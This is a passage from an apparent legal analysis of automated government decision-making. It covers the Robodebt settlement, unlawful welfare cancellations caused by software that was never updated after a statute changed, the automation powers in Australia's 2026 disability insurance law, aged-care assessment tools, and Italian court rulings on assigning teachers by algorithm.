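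Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The Commonwealth must pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the scheme, and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A company that funded the litigation receives A$35 million from the compensation money.

People from whom the department collected an unlawful debt can claim A$1,750 without proving any loss, unless a proper calculation shows that they owed at least as much as it collected. Those who did owe that much, or who paid nothing, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.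 Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the assessed ones by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful demands. One objector noted that the first settlement had not required people to register, and that many of those affected were unlikely to realise they now had to. The Commonwealth gets back any compensation money left over.

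The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure almost exactly equals the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money that nobody ever owed. The money the Commonwealth collected and had to repay, plus the settlements, comes to about A$1.4 billion. The scheme was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

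### The people behind the scheme

The software carried out a rule that people had proposed, questioned and approved. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the statute. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet had no reference to legal risk and included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found this assurance false and concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had apparently reversed.

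The Royal Commission thought it was clear by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. Both former ministers rejected the findings against them. A royal commission can criticise people and refer them to other bodies, but it cannot punish them.

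The new evidence allowed the class action to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. This civil wrong requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm. The claim concerned five senior officials, including the head of the Department of Human Services and its chief lawyer. A court could have examined what these officials knew, even though no official had considered most of the individual debts.

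The parties settled before any court tried the claim. Beach thought the main dispute would have been over the officials' states of mind, and that the Commonwealth could hardly have avoided responsibility if the claimants proved misfeasance. As the officials' employer, it was liable for wrongs they committed in the course of their work. Alternatively, ordinary agency rules would attribute their acts to the Commonwealth, because it had authorised the scheme or later adopted it. Neither basis for liability depends on whether a person or a program worked out the debt.

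The compensation therefore came from public funds, and the officials paid none of it. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not fine or demote those who had already left. According to the Mansfield Courier, the National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people when the government announced the new settlement in 2025, a decade after the scheme began.

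### When "must" became "may"

Unlike Robodebt, the Targeted Compliance Framework used software whose rule had once been lawful. The framework started in July 2018 and penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to look for work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, private employment firms record most of the failures, and the agency Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the heavier penalties. Someone who collects enough demerits enters a "penalty zone", where the next failure costs one week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person must wait four weeks and apply again.

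At that third failure, a Services Australia official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment. This raised no problem under the original statute, which said that the payment "must" be reduced or cancelled in those circumstances.

In April 2022 Parliament replaced "must" with "may". This gave officials a discretion, and they had to consider whether cancellation was the right response even when the person had no excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. However, nobody changed the software, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found that payments continued to stop as soon as an official recorded a failure. Officials did not consider whether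 to cancel either.

DEWR identified 985 of these cancellations, made between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 and affecting 964 people. The Ombudsman concluded that they were unlawful. That conclusion is an investigator's opinion and not a court ruling, but DEWR accepted all the recommendations.

These officials were in much the same position as Celantano, the tax officer in *Pintarich*. They had reached a conclusion about the excuse, and the software added a cancellation they had not considered. Under the majority's test in *Pintarich*, it is doubtful that there was any decision to cancel.

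But the welfare statute contains a computer-decision provision, under which a program's decisions count as those of DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official. The cancellations can therefore be attributed to the secretary. That does not make them lawful, because the program had no step for deciding whether cancellation was appropriate, which means the secretary failed to exercise the discretion. The provision also does not settle whether a program could ever exercise discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that courts have given no clear answer, and advises agencies to get outside legal advice before automating any discretion.

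### How two departments missed one word

DEWR had asked for the amendment but thought the new wording would only support what it already did. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new words meant. The lawyers later explained that the amendment was "never designed to support automation". In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that no process would change, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

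Testing did not reveal the problem. DEWR tested whether its software followed its business rules, and the software did. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had compared those rules with the amended statute.

Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and stopped the cancellations in July without a public announcement. The Ombudsman accepted that the legal position might have been unclear at first, but thought DEWR should have acted once it had the draft. By carrying on, it had left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

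### Repayment, and a partial restart

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) examined how DEWR treated the 964 people afterwards. Indigenous Australians made up 46% of them, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended 651 payments, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average was about A$1,445 per person, close to the four weeks of benefit that a person lost through a cancellation.

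DEWR paid compensation through a government scheme for losses caused by defective administration. Its policy was to pay people only if a lawful use of the discretion would have left them on benefits, because it said the scheme requires an individual assessment of the actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the cancellations were unlawful whatever an official might have decided, and that people had immediately lost money for food and rent. The reply is persuasive, since DEWR was asking people to help reconstruct, up to three years late, a decision that nobody had made. Its first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable.

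The Ombudsman made findings about the agencies and did not recommend disciplinary action in either report. The recommendations included annual training and a "placemat" to remind staff who is responsible for what when a law changes.

The 2022 statute that created the discretion also required DEWR's secretary to issue a set of safeguards, the Digital Protections Framework. After the Robodebt report, DEWR postponed the framework so that it would match the planned general law on automation. The Ombudsman answered that the secretary could have issued the safeguards and revised them later. They were still a draft in October 2026.

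That month DEWR restarted two other parts of the system: suspensions for refusing work, and cancellations for people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. For these cancellations, the software had started the four weeks from the wrong notice, a separate fault that gave people two fewer days to get in touch.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026) published a joint protest with other welfare groups, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimated that about 310,000 people had lost payments illegally. According to the statement, there were also more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year under the rules that were about to return. At that rate, 310,000 is nearly four years' worth, so the estimate seems to count almost every such cancellation as unlawful, including those of people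 who would not have got in touch in the extra two days. Even if most of the 310,000 would not have done so, the number harmed could be many times 964.

DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, starting with those who appear from its records most likely to qualify. The welfare groups want full back-pay for everyone affected. They also point out that suspensions, which private employment firms and automated systems can impose, continued throughout the pause.

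### Would a human decision-maker have helped?

The Royal Commission wrote that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm Robodebt did. An official who telephoned the woman in the example, or asked her employer for payslips, would have learned in minutes that she had earned nothing while on benefits. But this safeguard depends on the official making the inquiry. A rule that somebody must think before the department raises a debt would not have required the telephone call, and an official instructed to treat averaged income as proof would have confirmed the A$6,500 debt.

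A rule that a human must consider each debt would not have been very expensive to satisfy either. Spending an hour on each of the 433,000 people would have taken about 60 full-time staff over the life of the scheme. The department could have hired them, kept averaging incomes, and told every court that a human had considered each debt. The requirement that Amato relied on, that there be evidence capable of supporting the conclusion, was the better safeguard.

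Robodebt's designers decided in advance what would happen in every case of a certain type, and their decision was contrary to the statute. If the law accepts decisions made in advance, it matters a great deal whether someone independent checks the rule before the software applies it to hundreds of thousands of people.

Human judgement would have made more difference to the cancelled payments. DEWR recommended compensation only where it thought a lawful decision would have left the person on benefits, and it made 651 recommendations for 985 cancellations. By its assessment, an official who had considered the question would have kept roughly two-thirds of these people on their payments. The reviewers had hindsight and may have been generous after a public scandal, but the proportion is too high for these factors alone to explain.

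Yet the law already required that judgement, and a human official was handling every one of these cases. The computer system never prompted the official to decide whether to cancel. Requiring the official to record that decision on screen, with reasons, before a payment could be stopped would probably have prevented many of the cancellations.

The government has since promised human involvement in key parts of the process. DEWR's secretary, Duggan, said in the August 2026 statement *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for repeated failures would stay paused until the safeguards were ready, probably in early 2027. What officials can then achieve will depend partly on what they know about the person. The Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia interviews and found that the employment firms' records were thin and generic.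 In the third quarter of 2024, 61% of officials' findings that someone could not meet their obligations resulted from something the person had only just told them.

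## A statute that lets a computer form a state of mind: Australia's disability insurance law of 2026

The cancellations of welfare payments counted as a departmental secretary's decisions because of section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a typical computer-decision provision. It lets the secretary arrange for computer programs to be used, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions. A program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The permission overcomes the objection that nobody gave a machine the power to act, and the attribution makes the secretary responsible for the machine's output.

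*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) cites an official count of 46 such provisions in federal statutes by 2024. A journalist had found 29 in 2017. The three researchers, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, complain that Parliament has added the provisions one at a time, many without any safeguards.

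Section 6A covers decisions but does not mention the state of mind a decision may require. Where a statute requires the secretary to be satisfied of something, the department can argue that attributing the decision to the secretary also attributes the satisfaction behind it. A claimant can reply, relying on *Pintarich*, that the section attributes only the result, and that nobody reached the conclusion the statute requires. In August 2026 Parliament addressed this problem for one scheme by amending the disability insurance law to list "a state of mind being formed" among the things a program may do.

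Attributing a computer's decision to a person also matters for a constitutional reason. Section 75(v) of the Australian Constitution lets people ask the High Court for orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth" who exceeds a power or refuses to use it, and Parliament cannot remove that option. A program holds no office, so the claimant has to name a person. Brennan and colleagues want every computer-decision provision to identify the officers responsible. The disability law names the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme. Where an agency uses software without any such provision, a claimant may first have to argue about who acted.

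### Authority for 660,000 claims a day

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which dates from 2013, pays for care, therapy and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The amendment is mainly a cost-cutting law. The government expected its reforms to reduce spending growth by A$37.8 billion over four years. Besides setting rules for automation, the bill tightens entry to the scheme and cuts some budgets.

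The government made its case for automation in the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The agency processes more than 660,000 claims for payment a day, which it says it could not do by hand. Having staff spend two minutes on each claim would take about 2,900 full-time workers every day of the week, so the argument is strong for routine payments. The government also expects software to sort supports into the same categories for everyone, and it promises that people will keep making the complex decisions.

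The agency already used software for much of this work, but the amendment gives it express authority only from 27 August 2026, a week after the Governor-General signed the law. Brennan and colleagues object to an agency building a system first and asking Parliament for permission later.

### Turning satisfaction into a list

Section 59B allows the chief executive to arrange in writing for programs to take "administrative action", which covers making all or part of a decision, using a power, performing a duty, and failing to do any of these. The programs operate under the chief executive's "oversight", which sounds looser than the "control" required by section 6A. Under section 59B(4), the action may involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian statute that expressly allows the automation of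 discretion.

The permission applies only to "designated provisions" of the disability statute. Section 59C lists four: the contents of participants' existing plans, payments, claims for payment, and price limits. The minister can add any other provision of the statute, although either house of Parliament can veto the addition. If the added provision calls for discretion, judgement or a state of mind, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The government was already considering adding the age and residency tests for joining the scheme.

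Section 59D requires the chief executive to make a "standard operating procedure instrument" before a program can do anything that calls for discretion, judgement or a state of mind. This public document sets out particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. Any case outside them goes to a human.

Suppose a care provider helps a participant on 1 December 2026 and claims payment on 15 March 2027. The agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the approved form and on time. The time limit is now 90 days, and the instrument could state that the chief executive is never satisfied when a claim arrives after that limit. The program would then count 104 days and refuse the claim. Under section 59B(5), the refusal would be the chief executive's own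 action "for all purposes".

The chief executive formed a view in advance about every late claim, and the program identified a claim that fitted it. The program did not itself form a view of the claim in any ordinary sense. The court in *Pintarich* left open whether thinking done in advance is enough, but Parliament has provided that it is enough for this scheme.

This also changes what a court would examine. The tax office defeated Pintarich with its officer's evidence about what the officer had been thinking. A participant who challenges the refusal of a late claim can instead compare the outcome with a published document. The agency also cannot disown a favourable outcome merely because no human thought about it. But the attribution covers only what a program does "under an arrangement", so the agency could still argue that a malfunction, or sending the wrong template, fell outside the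 arrangement.

### A discretion that always goes one way

People can argue about how a discretion should be exercised, but not about a count of days. An instrument that specifies how a discretion must "always" be exercised removes that room for argument in every case on its list.

In the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, the government says that people will still handle "truly discretionary" circumstances. Its example of a decision that could be automated is a claim for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan, which any official would approve. The power to automate discretion adds convenience and does little harm if the instruments cover only such cases, but if they go further, participants lose the chance to persuade anyone before the agency decides.

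The chief executive is the first to judge whether an instrument goes too far, and must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective and that the chief executive could lawfully reach the specified outcome. The government's assurances are weaker than a statutory guarantee would have been. For instance, a participant who has lost money to fraud can ask the agency to pay more than the plan allows, and the government says only that a human "would likely" decide the request.

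Brennan and colleagues propose the opposite default, in which Parliament would generally forbid automating discretion except where the outcome clearly benefits the person. They noticed that every example in the government's original memorandum involved refusing a claim. The equipment example in the revised memorandum is an approval, which their exception would allow.

They also argue that even sophisticated AI can rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance. That claim is too strong for systems that can read a participant's whole file. Their case does not depend on it, though, because Parliament gave the discretion to an official, and a more perceptive program is still not that official.

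### What counts as objective

The requirement of objective circumstances restricts only the form of a rule, so an objective rule can still be wrong. An instrument that treated Robodebt's averaged income as proof of a debt would have met the requirement, because a program could calculate the figure.

A judgement can also enter through the data. "The participant scored below 40 on the assessment" is an objective circumstance, since a program can read the score, but the difficult questions are how someone produced the score and why the limit is 40. The same applies to a fraud score from a learned model. The government describes the instruments as decision trees, but a branch in a tree can depend on a model's output.

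Programs can also detect a growing range of circumstances. In 2013 a program could check whether a claim had a date, while a current AI model can read a therapist's letter and report whether it supports the need for a wheelchair. The amendment's new definitions do not cover "computer program", so a future chief executive might regard the letter's meaning as something a program can ascertain. A court could disagree and hold that deciding whether a letter supports a need is a matter of judgement, however well software does it. The government's stated aim of leaving real judgement to people would support that view.

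Other duties offer more protection. Under section 59E the chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do. The government suggests legal checks, testing and audits. Failing to take those steps does not by itself invalidate what the program did because, the government says, doubt about thousands of automated decisions a day could interrupt people's support. Brennan and colleagues add that nobody outside the agency has the job of checking whether it complies.

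The agency's protection is limited. According to a note in the statute, an automated action may be invalid even if the chief executive took every reasonable step, and the government says judicial review remains available. A debt based on averaged income would therefore still fail for lack of evidence. A claimant would challenge the debt itself, because proving that the agency had tested its software badly would not be enough.

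The law might also have caught the fault behind the cancelled welfare payments. In the disability scheme, changing "must" to "may" would turn a mechanical step into a discretion, and the program could not continue without an instrument, though somebody would still have to notice the change. The clauses that protect validity cover the reasonable steps and the notices to participants, but not the duty to make an instrument, so a participant could argue that cancellations made without one had no legal basis.

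### What changed before the bill passed

The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, and a Senate committee then took evidence on it. The House of Representatives agreed to a first set of changes on 1 July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists only one change on automation, which requires the chief executive to publish a proposed instrument on the agency's website seven days before making it.

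The seven days' notice does not amount to consultation, because the chief executive does not have to invite comments or answer them. Parliament cannot veto an instrument, although it can veto the minister's additions to the list of designated provisions. The Parliamentary Library quotes the researcher Georgia van Toorn, who argues that if algorithms decide who gets support, everything about them must be open to scrutiny, including their training data. The instruments will disclose the rules, but the law does not require the agency to publish its code or test results.

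The Senate made further changes on 18 August, and Parliament passed the bill the next day. abilityNEWS's *The Week that Was* (2026) counted 63 Senate amendments, none of them sought by independents or disability advocates. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) mentions no change to the automation rules. The power to automate discretion, judgement and states of mind therefore appears to have become law as the government proposed it, except for the added week's notice. Neither set of changes gave participants a right to have a human reconsider an automated outcome, or staff a power to override one.

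Two of the August changes nevertheless affect who is accountable for automated outcomes. The agency must now tell people that they owe a debt and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. These duties apply whether a person or a program calculated the debt. They would have helped many people who received Robodebt demands.

Under the other change, if a participant asks the agency to reassess their plan early and it does not answer within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused and the participant can seek review. This refusal involves no mental process and no letter. Parliament created it so that an agency could not prevent a review by doing nothing. A statute can therefore remove the need for a mental process to benefit the person affected, as well as for the agency's convenience.

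An independent reviewer must examine how the whole amendment has worked. The government's memorandum has the review starting in October 2027, while its July fact sheet puts it in 2029. The topics the reviewer must consider include rights of review and appeal, but not automation.

### Who can correct the program

If an automated outcome is not "correct or preferable", only the chief executive can substitute another. The powers over automation, including this one, are the only powers the law expressly forbids the chief executive to delegate. The government wanted responsibility to stay at the top of the agency and be easy to trace.

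A program can form the state of mind needed to refuse a claim, but correcting the refusal requires a human, the chief executive, to be personally satisfied. If programs handled all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 errors to consider every day. Brennan and colleagues predict backlogs and expect small errors to grow while awaiting correction. They also point out that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request, which makes the participant a "supplicant". They want ordinary officers to have the power to correct errors.

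The chief executive can also use the power against the participant, because the law does not limit substitution to errors that harmed someone. A substituted decision takes effect from the day of the original one unless the chief executive chooses a later date. The government says this puts people in the position a correct decision would have left them in. However, a participant could spend money after an automatic approval and later learn that the chief executive had replaced the approval with a refusal from the first day. This is close to what happened to Pintarich, except that the agency would be using a statutory power and a court could review its use. Brennan and colleagues would allow a harmful substitution only on clear and justifiable grounds.

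There are ways to correct a mistake besides substitution. Someone whose claim exceeded a price limit because of a typing error can submit it again. The agency also has a complaints process, and any right to merits review under the statute applies equally to automated decisions.

Brennan and colleagues feared that the law would weaken internal review. The disability statute bars anyone involved in a decision from reviewing it, and the law now treats the chief executive as having made every automated decision. Section 59B(6) partly addresses this by letting the chief executive review those decisions personally. Reviewing a decision is also a separate power from substituting one, and the ban on delegation covers only the powers over automation, so staff can presumably still conduct reviews. The fear seems overstated on this point, though the statute could have been clearer.

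To use these routes, people need to know what happened. If another rule already entitles them to a notice, the notice must include a statement that a computer program took the action, but it need not explain why the program reached that outcome. Omitting this statement does not invalidate the action. The agency's annual report must describe the "kinds" of automated action that the chief executive found wrong or replaced, but it need not give numbers, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a kind of error occurred twice or 20,000 times. Brennan and colleagues asked for published error rates and for an explanation of each decision.

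### Outcomes that nobody decides

Some automation falls outside these rules because, according to the government, it involves no decision. The government's example is plan renewal. From February 2027, when a participant's plan runs out, a new one will replace it automatically with the same supports, less any budget cuts that apply. Unspent money will not carry over. The statute itself creates the new plan, and software only puts it into effect.

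A participant could therefore have less money for support even though no official, and no program acting for an official, has decided anything about them. The chief executive needs no instrument, and there is no automated decision to replace. Participants can ask for a change to the plan if their needs or circumstances have changed significantly. They can also blame the minister, who decides which categories of support to cut, but that decision is about large groups of people. Brennan and colleagues doubt that automatic renewal is fair when someone's circumstances may have changed since the last plan.

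The scheme promises on its website (NDIS, 2026) that people will continue to make decisions that are complex or need judgement, "such as on plans". The statute does not quite guarantee this, because one of the four designated provisions is the whole of section 33, which governs what goes into existing plans. The government says it needs this so that software can sort supports into groups, which is a much smaller task. If a later chief executive wanted to automate more of section 33, the limit would be the requirement of objective circumstances, not the promise.

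### An assessor who cannot change the answer

Aged care shows most clearly why a human needs the power to override a computer. The federal health department introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024 to determine how much help older people receive at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and the tool produces an outcome that the assessor has to accept.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. Unlike the tax officer in *Pintarich*, these assessors had reached a conclusion. A court that looked only for a human mind in the process would therefore find one, even though the assessor's conclusion could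 not change the applicant's result.

Brennan and colleagues report that people had asked for 834 reviews by March 2026 and demand for advocates' help had risen by 50% since the tool was introduced. Without the total number of assessments, it is hard to say how often the tool goes wrong, and other changes to aged care may explain some of the demand. The Ombudsman's criticism does not depend on the error rate, because somebody must be able to correct even a rare bad result.

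The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's interim report in November called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. An override would allow for human judgement before the outcome is decided, whereas a frail person who has to rely on a later review must manage with too little help until someone reconsiders the case.

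The disability scheme may face a similar problem. From April 2027 the agency will introduce a new planning process in which staff interview participants using an assessment tool called I-CAN. Under the plans that Brennan and colleagues describe, staff could not amend the resulting budget and could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. The researchers answer that a human reduces automation only by having "real power over the outcome".

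The health department also proposed to treat the assessment as an input to the plan and not as a reviewable decision, which could limit the Administrative Review Tribunal's power to review the merits of the agency's decisions. The tribunal could then send a participant back for another assessment but could not change the plan. In 2024–25, the agency's decision changed in 73% of the cases that participants took to the tribunal. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, but at that rate participants could lose a lot if the tribunal can no longer replace a bad plan. When the government explained the bill, it did not list the new planning provisions for automation, because it was still working out the process.

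### Proposals for a general law

Each of these systems has its own rules, although the Robodebt inquiry recommended a common legal framework in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, but had published no result by May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues. The government has since taken the matter up again, with the Attorney-General in charge, iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

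Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* on 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the disability amendment became law. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX (2026), a site that tracks Parliament, the bill would require federal agencies to assess the risks of significant automated actions, explain them to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would also prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

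Chaney's bill would regulate automation that other statutes allow, without giving agencies any new power to automate. It could therefore restrict what Parliament has just permitted in the disability scheme, to an extent that would depend on the exceptions. A bill from an independent member rarely passes without the government's support, and the government has recently chosen the opposite rule for disability insurance.

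A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act creates a more modest duty, due to begin on 10 December 2026. Agencies and many businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. The duty also covers programs that do much of the work before a human decides, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official approve each result. But a privacy policy describes a system only in general, so someone whose claim was refused would learn from it that the agency uses software for such decisions, but not whether a program refused their claim or why.

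## Teachers placed by algorithm: the Italian courts

Under an Australian statute, a program's output can count as an official's decision. Italian courts had to decide this question without such a statute, in disputes about where schoolteachers would work. According to Galetta and D'Ancona's *Italy* (2026), Italian law still has no general definition of an automated decision, and a 2016 reform repealed an earlier rule on using automated systems in public decisions. The judges therefore applied the general law on how officials must act.

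In 2015 the education ministry began a large programme of permanent hiring. Teachers were ranked in lists by their points, and each applicant ranked every province in the country by preference. The statute required the ministry to go through each teacher's provinces in order of preference and, within each province, through the types of post in order of preference. The ministry used software to do this.

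In September 2015 a group of upper secondary teachers on the lists for Bari, in southern Italy, received offers of posts in distant provinces, teaching subjects and age groups they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the programme, teachers ranked below them got permanent posts in their home province and chosen subject. The higher-ranked teachers sued in January 2016.

The software may not have caused this reversal. The ministry filled existing vacancies in the earlier phase and newly created posts in the later one, so a highly ranked teacher could have been committed to a distant vacancy before the local posts came up. But the ministry never explained the process well enough for anyone to tell.

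The ministry used software again in 2016 to transfer teachers between areas, and many more of them sued. The Gilda, a teachers' union, asked to see the source code, but the ministry refused until it lost in Rome's regional administrative court in TAR Lazio (2017). Four engineers then examined the code for the union. Molise Tabloid reports that they found a bloated program written partly in COBOL, an early programming language, and partly in C. Some lines of code, files the program relied on and the description of its database were missing. The engineers could not establish whether the ministry or its contractor had prepared the data. The union had an interest in blaming the software, but without the missing files nobody could have reconstructed how a particular teacher was assigned to a particular place.

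### An "impersonal" procedure

In 2018 the Rome court annulled the transfers of several groups of teachers. It repeated its reasoning in a 2019 ruling, which appears in La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019). The judges held that no real administrative activity had taken place, because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an "impersonal" algorithm that could not assess individual cases. They said the number of teachers and provinces involved could not justify this. Italy's 1990 statute on administrative procedure gives people the right to take part in a procedure, see the documents and receive reasons, and the judges thought no algorithm could ever secure these rights. Without reasons, a teacher cannot work out what to challenge and a judge cannot follow how the ministry reached its result.

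This is close to the Australian view that a decision needs a mental process, but here the reasoning helped the people who sued. The Italian teachers won because nobody had examined their cases, and the Rome court treated the transfers as purported decisions that a court could annul. Pintarich lost because the Australian judges found that nobody had decided to waive his interest, so there was nothing that could bind the tax office.

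The court's argument about reasons is stronger than its argument about human activity. The hiring statute fixed the order in which the ministry had to consider provinces and posts, so an official applying it by hand would have had no discretion and would probably have made more mistakes. But a teacher sent hundreds of kilometres from home needed to know why, whether an official or an algorithm did the matching.

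### A rule that people wrote

After losing in the Rome court in 2016, the Bari teachers appealed to the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court, and won in April 2019. In *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), the judges said that agencies should generally be encouraged to automate large, standardised procedures that rest on verifiable data and leave no discretion, because software is faster and removes the risk of a careless or dishonest official.

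The judges' main step was to classify the algorithm as an administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies. The rule must therefore be public, reasonable and proportionate, like any other rule an agency makes, and a court can review it in full. They accepted that software has no discretion of its own. The agency must exercise any discretion when it designs the program, and must provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely.

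The ministry had not met this standard. Nobody could understand how it had assigned the posts, and the judges held that this alone invalidated the procedure. They also thought the results conflicted with the order of preferences in the hiring statute.

Seven weeks later the Rome court repeated its 2018 reasoning in another case. In December the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) addressed that reasoning directly, on the ministry's appeal against one of the 2018 rulings. The ministry lost again, but on different grounds. The judges refused to apply every detail of a procedural statute written before such software existed, and they rejected the lower court's references to Orwell. They faulted the transfers because the ministry had simply assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful. An agency has to prove this each time, at least by explaining what instructions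 it gave and how the program worked.

Lower courts have since applied this burden of proof. In a 2023 transfer case reported by La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), the labour court in Bari held that using an AI system does not in itself make a transfer procedure lawful. The court required proof that the system applied lawful criteria.

### The office that holds the power

In its December judgment, the Consiglio di Stato attributed the outcome to the public office that holds the power under the statute. The judges described the algorithm as an organisational tool that an office may use to gather and process information, but that does not replace the office. They added that the official in charge of a procedure obviously cannot be a machine unless a statute expressly provides for it.

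The office responsible for an algorithm's outcome must also be able to check that the outcome is logical and lawful. In Italy this is one of the minimum conditions for using an algorithm at all. Australia's disability law, by contrast, treats a program's action as the chief executive's whether or not the chief executive could have checked it. An Italian office that fails to meet the condition is still responsible for the outcome, since the judges did not say otherwise. It has to defend the outcome and will probably lose.

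The ministry could not use its contractor to justify secrecy either. The judges said that a company supplying software used to exercise public power accepts the transparency this requires, so it cannot rely on commercial confidentiality.

The teachers got a correction, but slowly. In August 2017 the Consiglio di Stato ordered the ministry to review the Bari group's posts "beyond computer automatisms", and the ministry did so a year later, almost three years after the original offers. The ministry also had to pay €6,000 in legal costs. In the December case each side paid its own costs because the legal questions were new. Neither judgment awarded compensation or held an individual official responsible.

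### What an agency has to show

The December judgment sets out three principles, which the judges drew mainly from EU data protection law. The government has since written them into Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code, a legislative decree quoted in *Attività amministrativa e applicazione algoritmi*. A company that bids for public work can therefore rely on legislation as well as case law.

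The algorithm must be knowable. People have a right to know that an agency is using one in their case and to get meaningful information about its logic. The agency must be able to say who wrote the program, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data count as relevant. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in words that citizens and judges can follow, so publishing the code is not enough. For the Bari teachers, the ministry would have had to explain how it ordered the phases and preferences, and give enough information about the available posts to check an individual teacher's placement.

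The algorithm must not be the sole basis of the decision, a principle that comes from the EU right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Somebody must be able to "control, validate or refute" the automated result. It is not obvious how this fits with the same court's praise for software that leads to a final decision without human intervention. If an official had to consider every placement, most of the gain in speed would disappear. The two positions are compatible if the principle allows the agency to let the program run, provided that an official has the authority and information to correct any result. The Australian aged-care system would not meet even this modest requirement, because assessors could not change their tool's answer.

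The algorithm must not discriminate, so the agency has to correct inaccurate data, reduce the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects, which requires the cooperation of the people who build the system. But in the December case the unequal treatment came from the ministry's own rules, and even a perfectly accurate program would have applied it. Teachers in posts supporting pupils with disabilities had to stay in such posts for five years, and the ministry made no exception to let them compete for ordinary posts in the 2016 transfers, although the hiring statute waived a comparable three-year restriction on changing schools. The judges found the missing exception unlawful as well.

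### When nobody wrote the rule

Both judgments concerned programs in which people had written every step, and the reasoning in the April 2019 judgment depends on that. Nobody has written the rule in a learned model. The April judgment mentions deep learning only to say that an agency must keep testing and updating such systems. Testing can show how often a model is right, but it does not give the agency a legal rule to publish.

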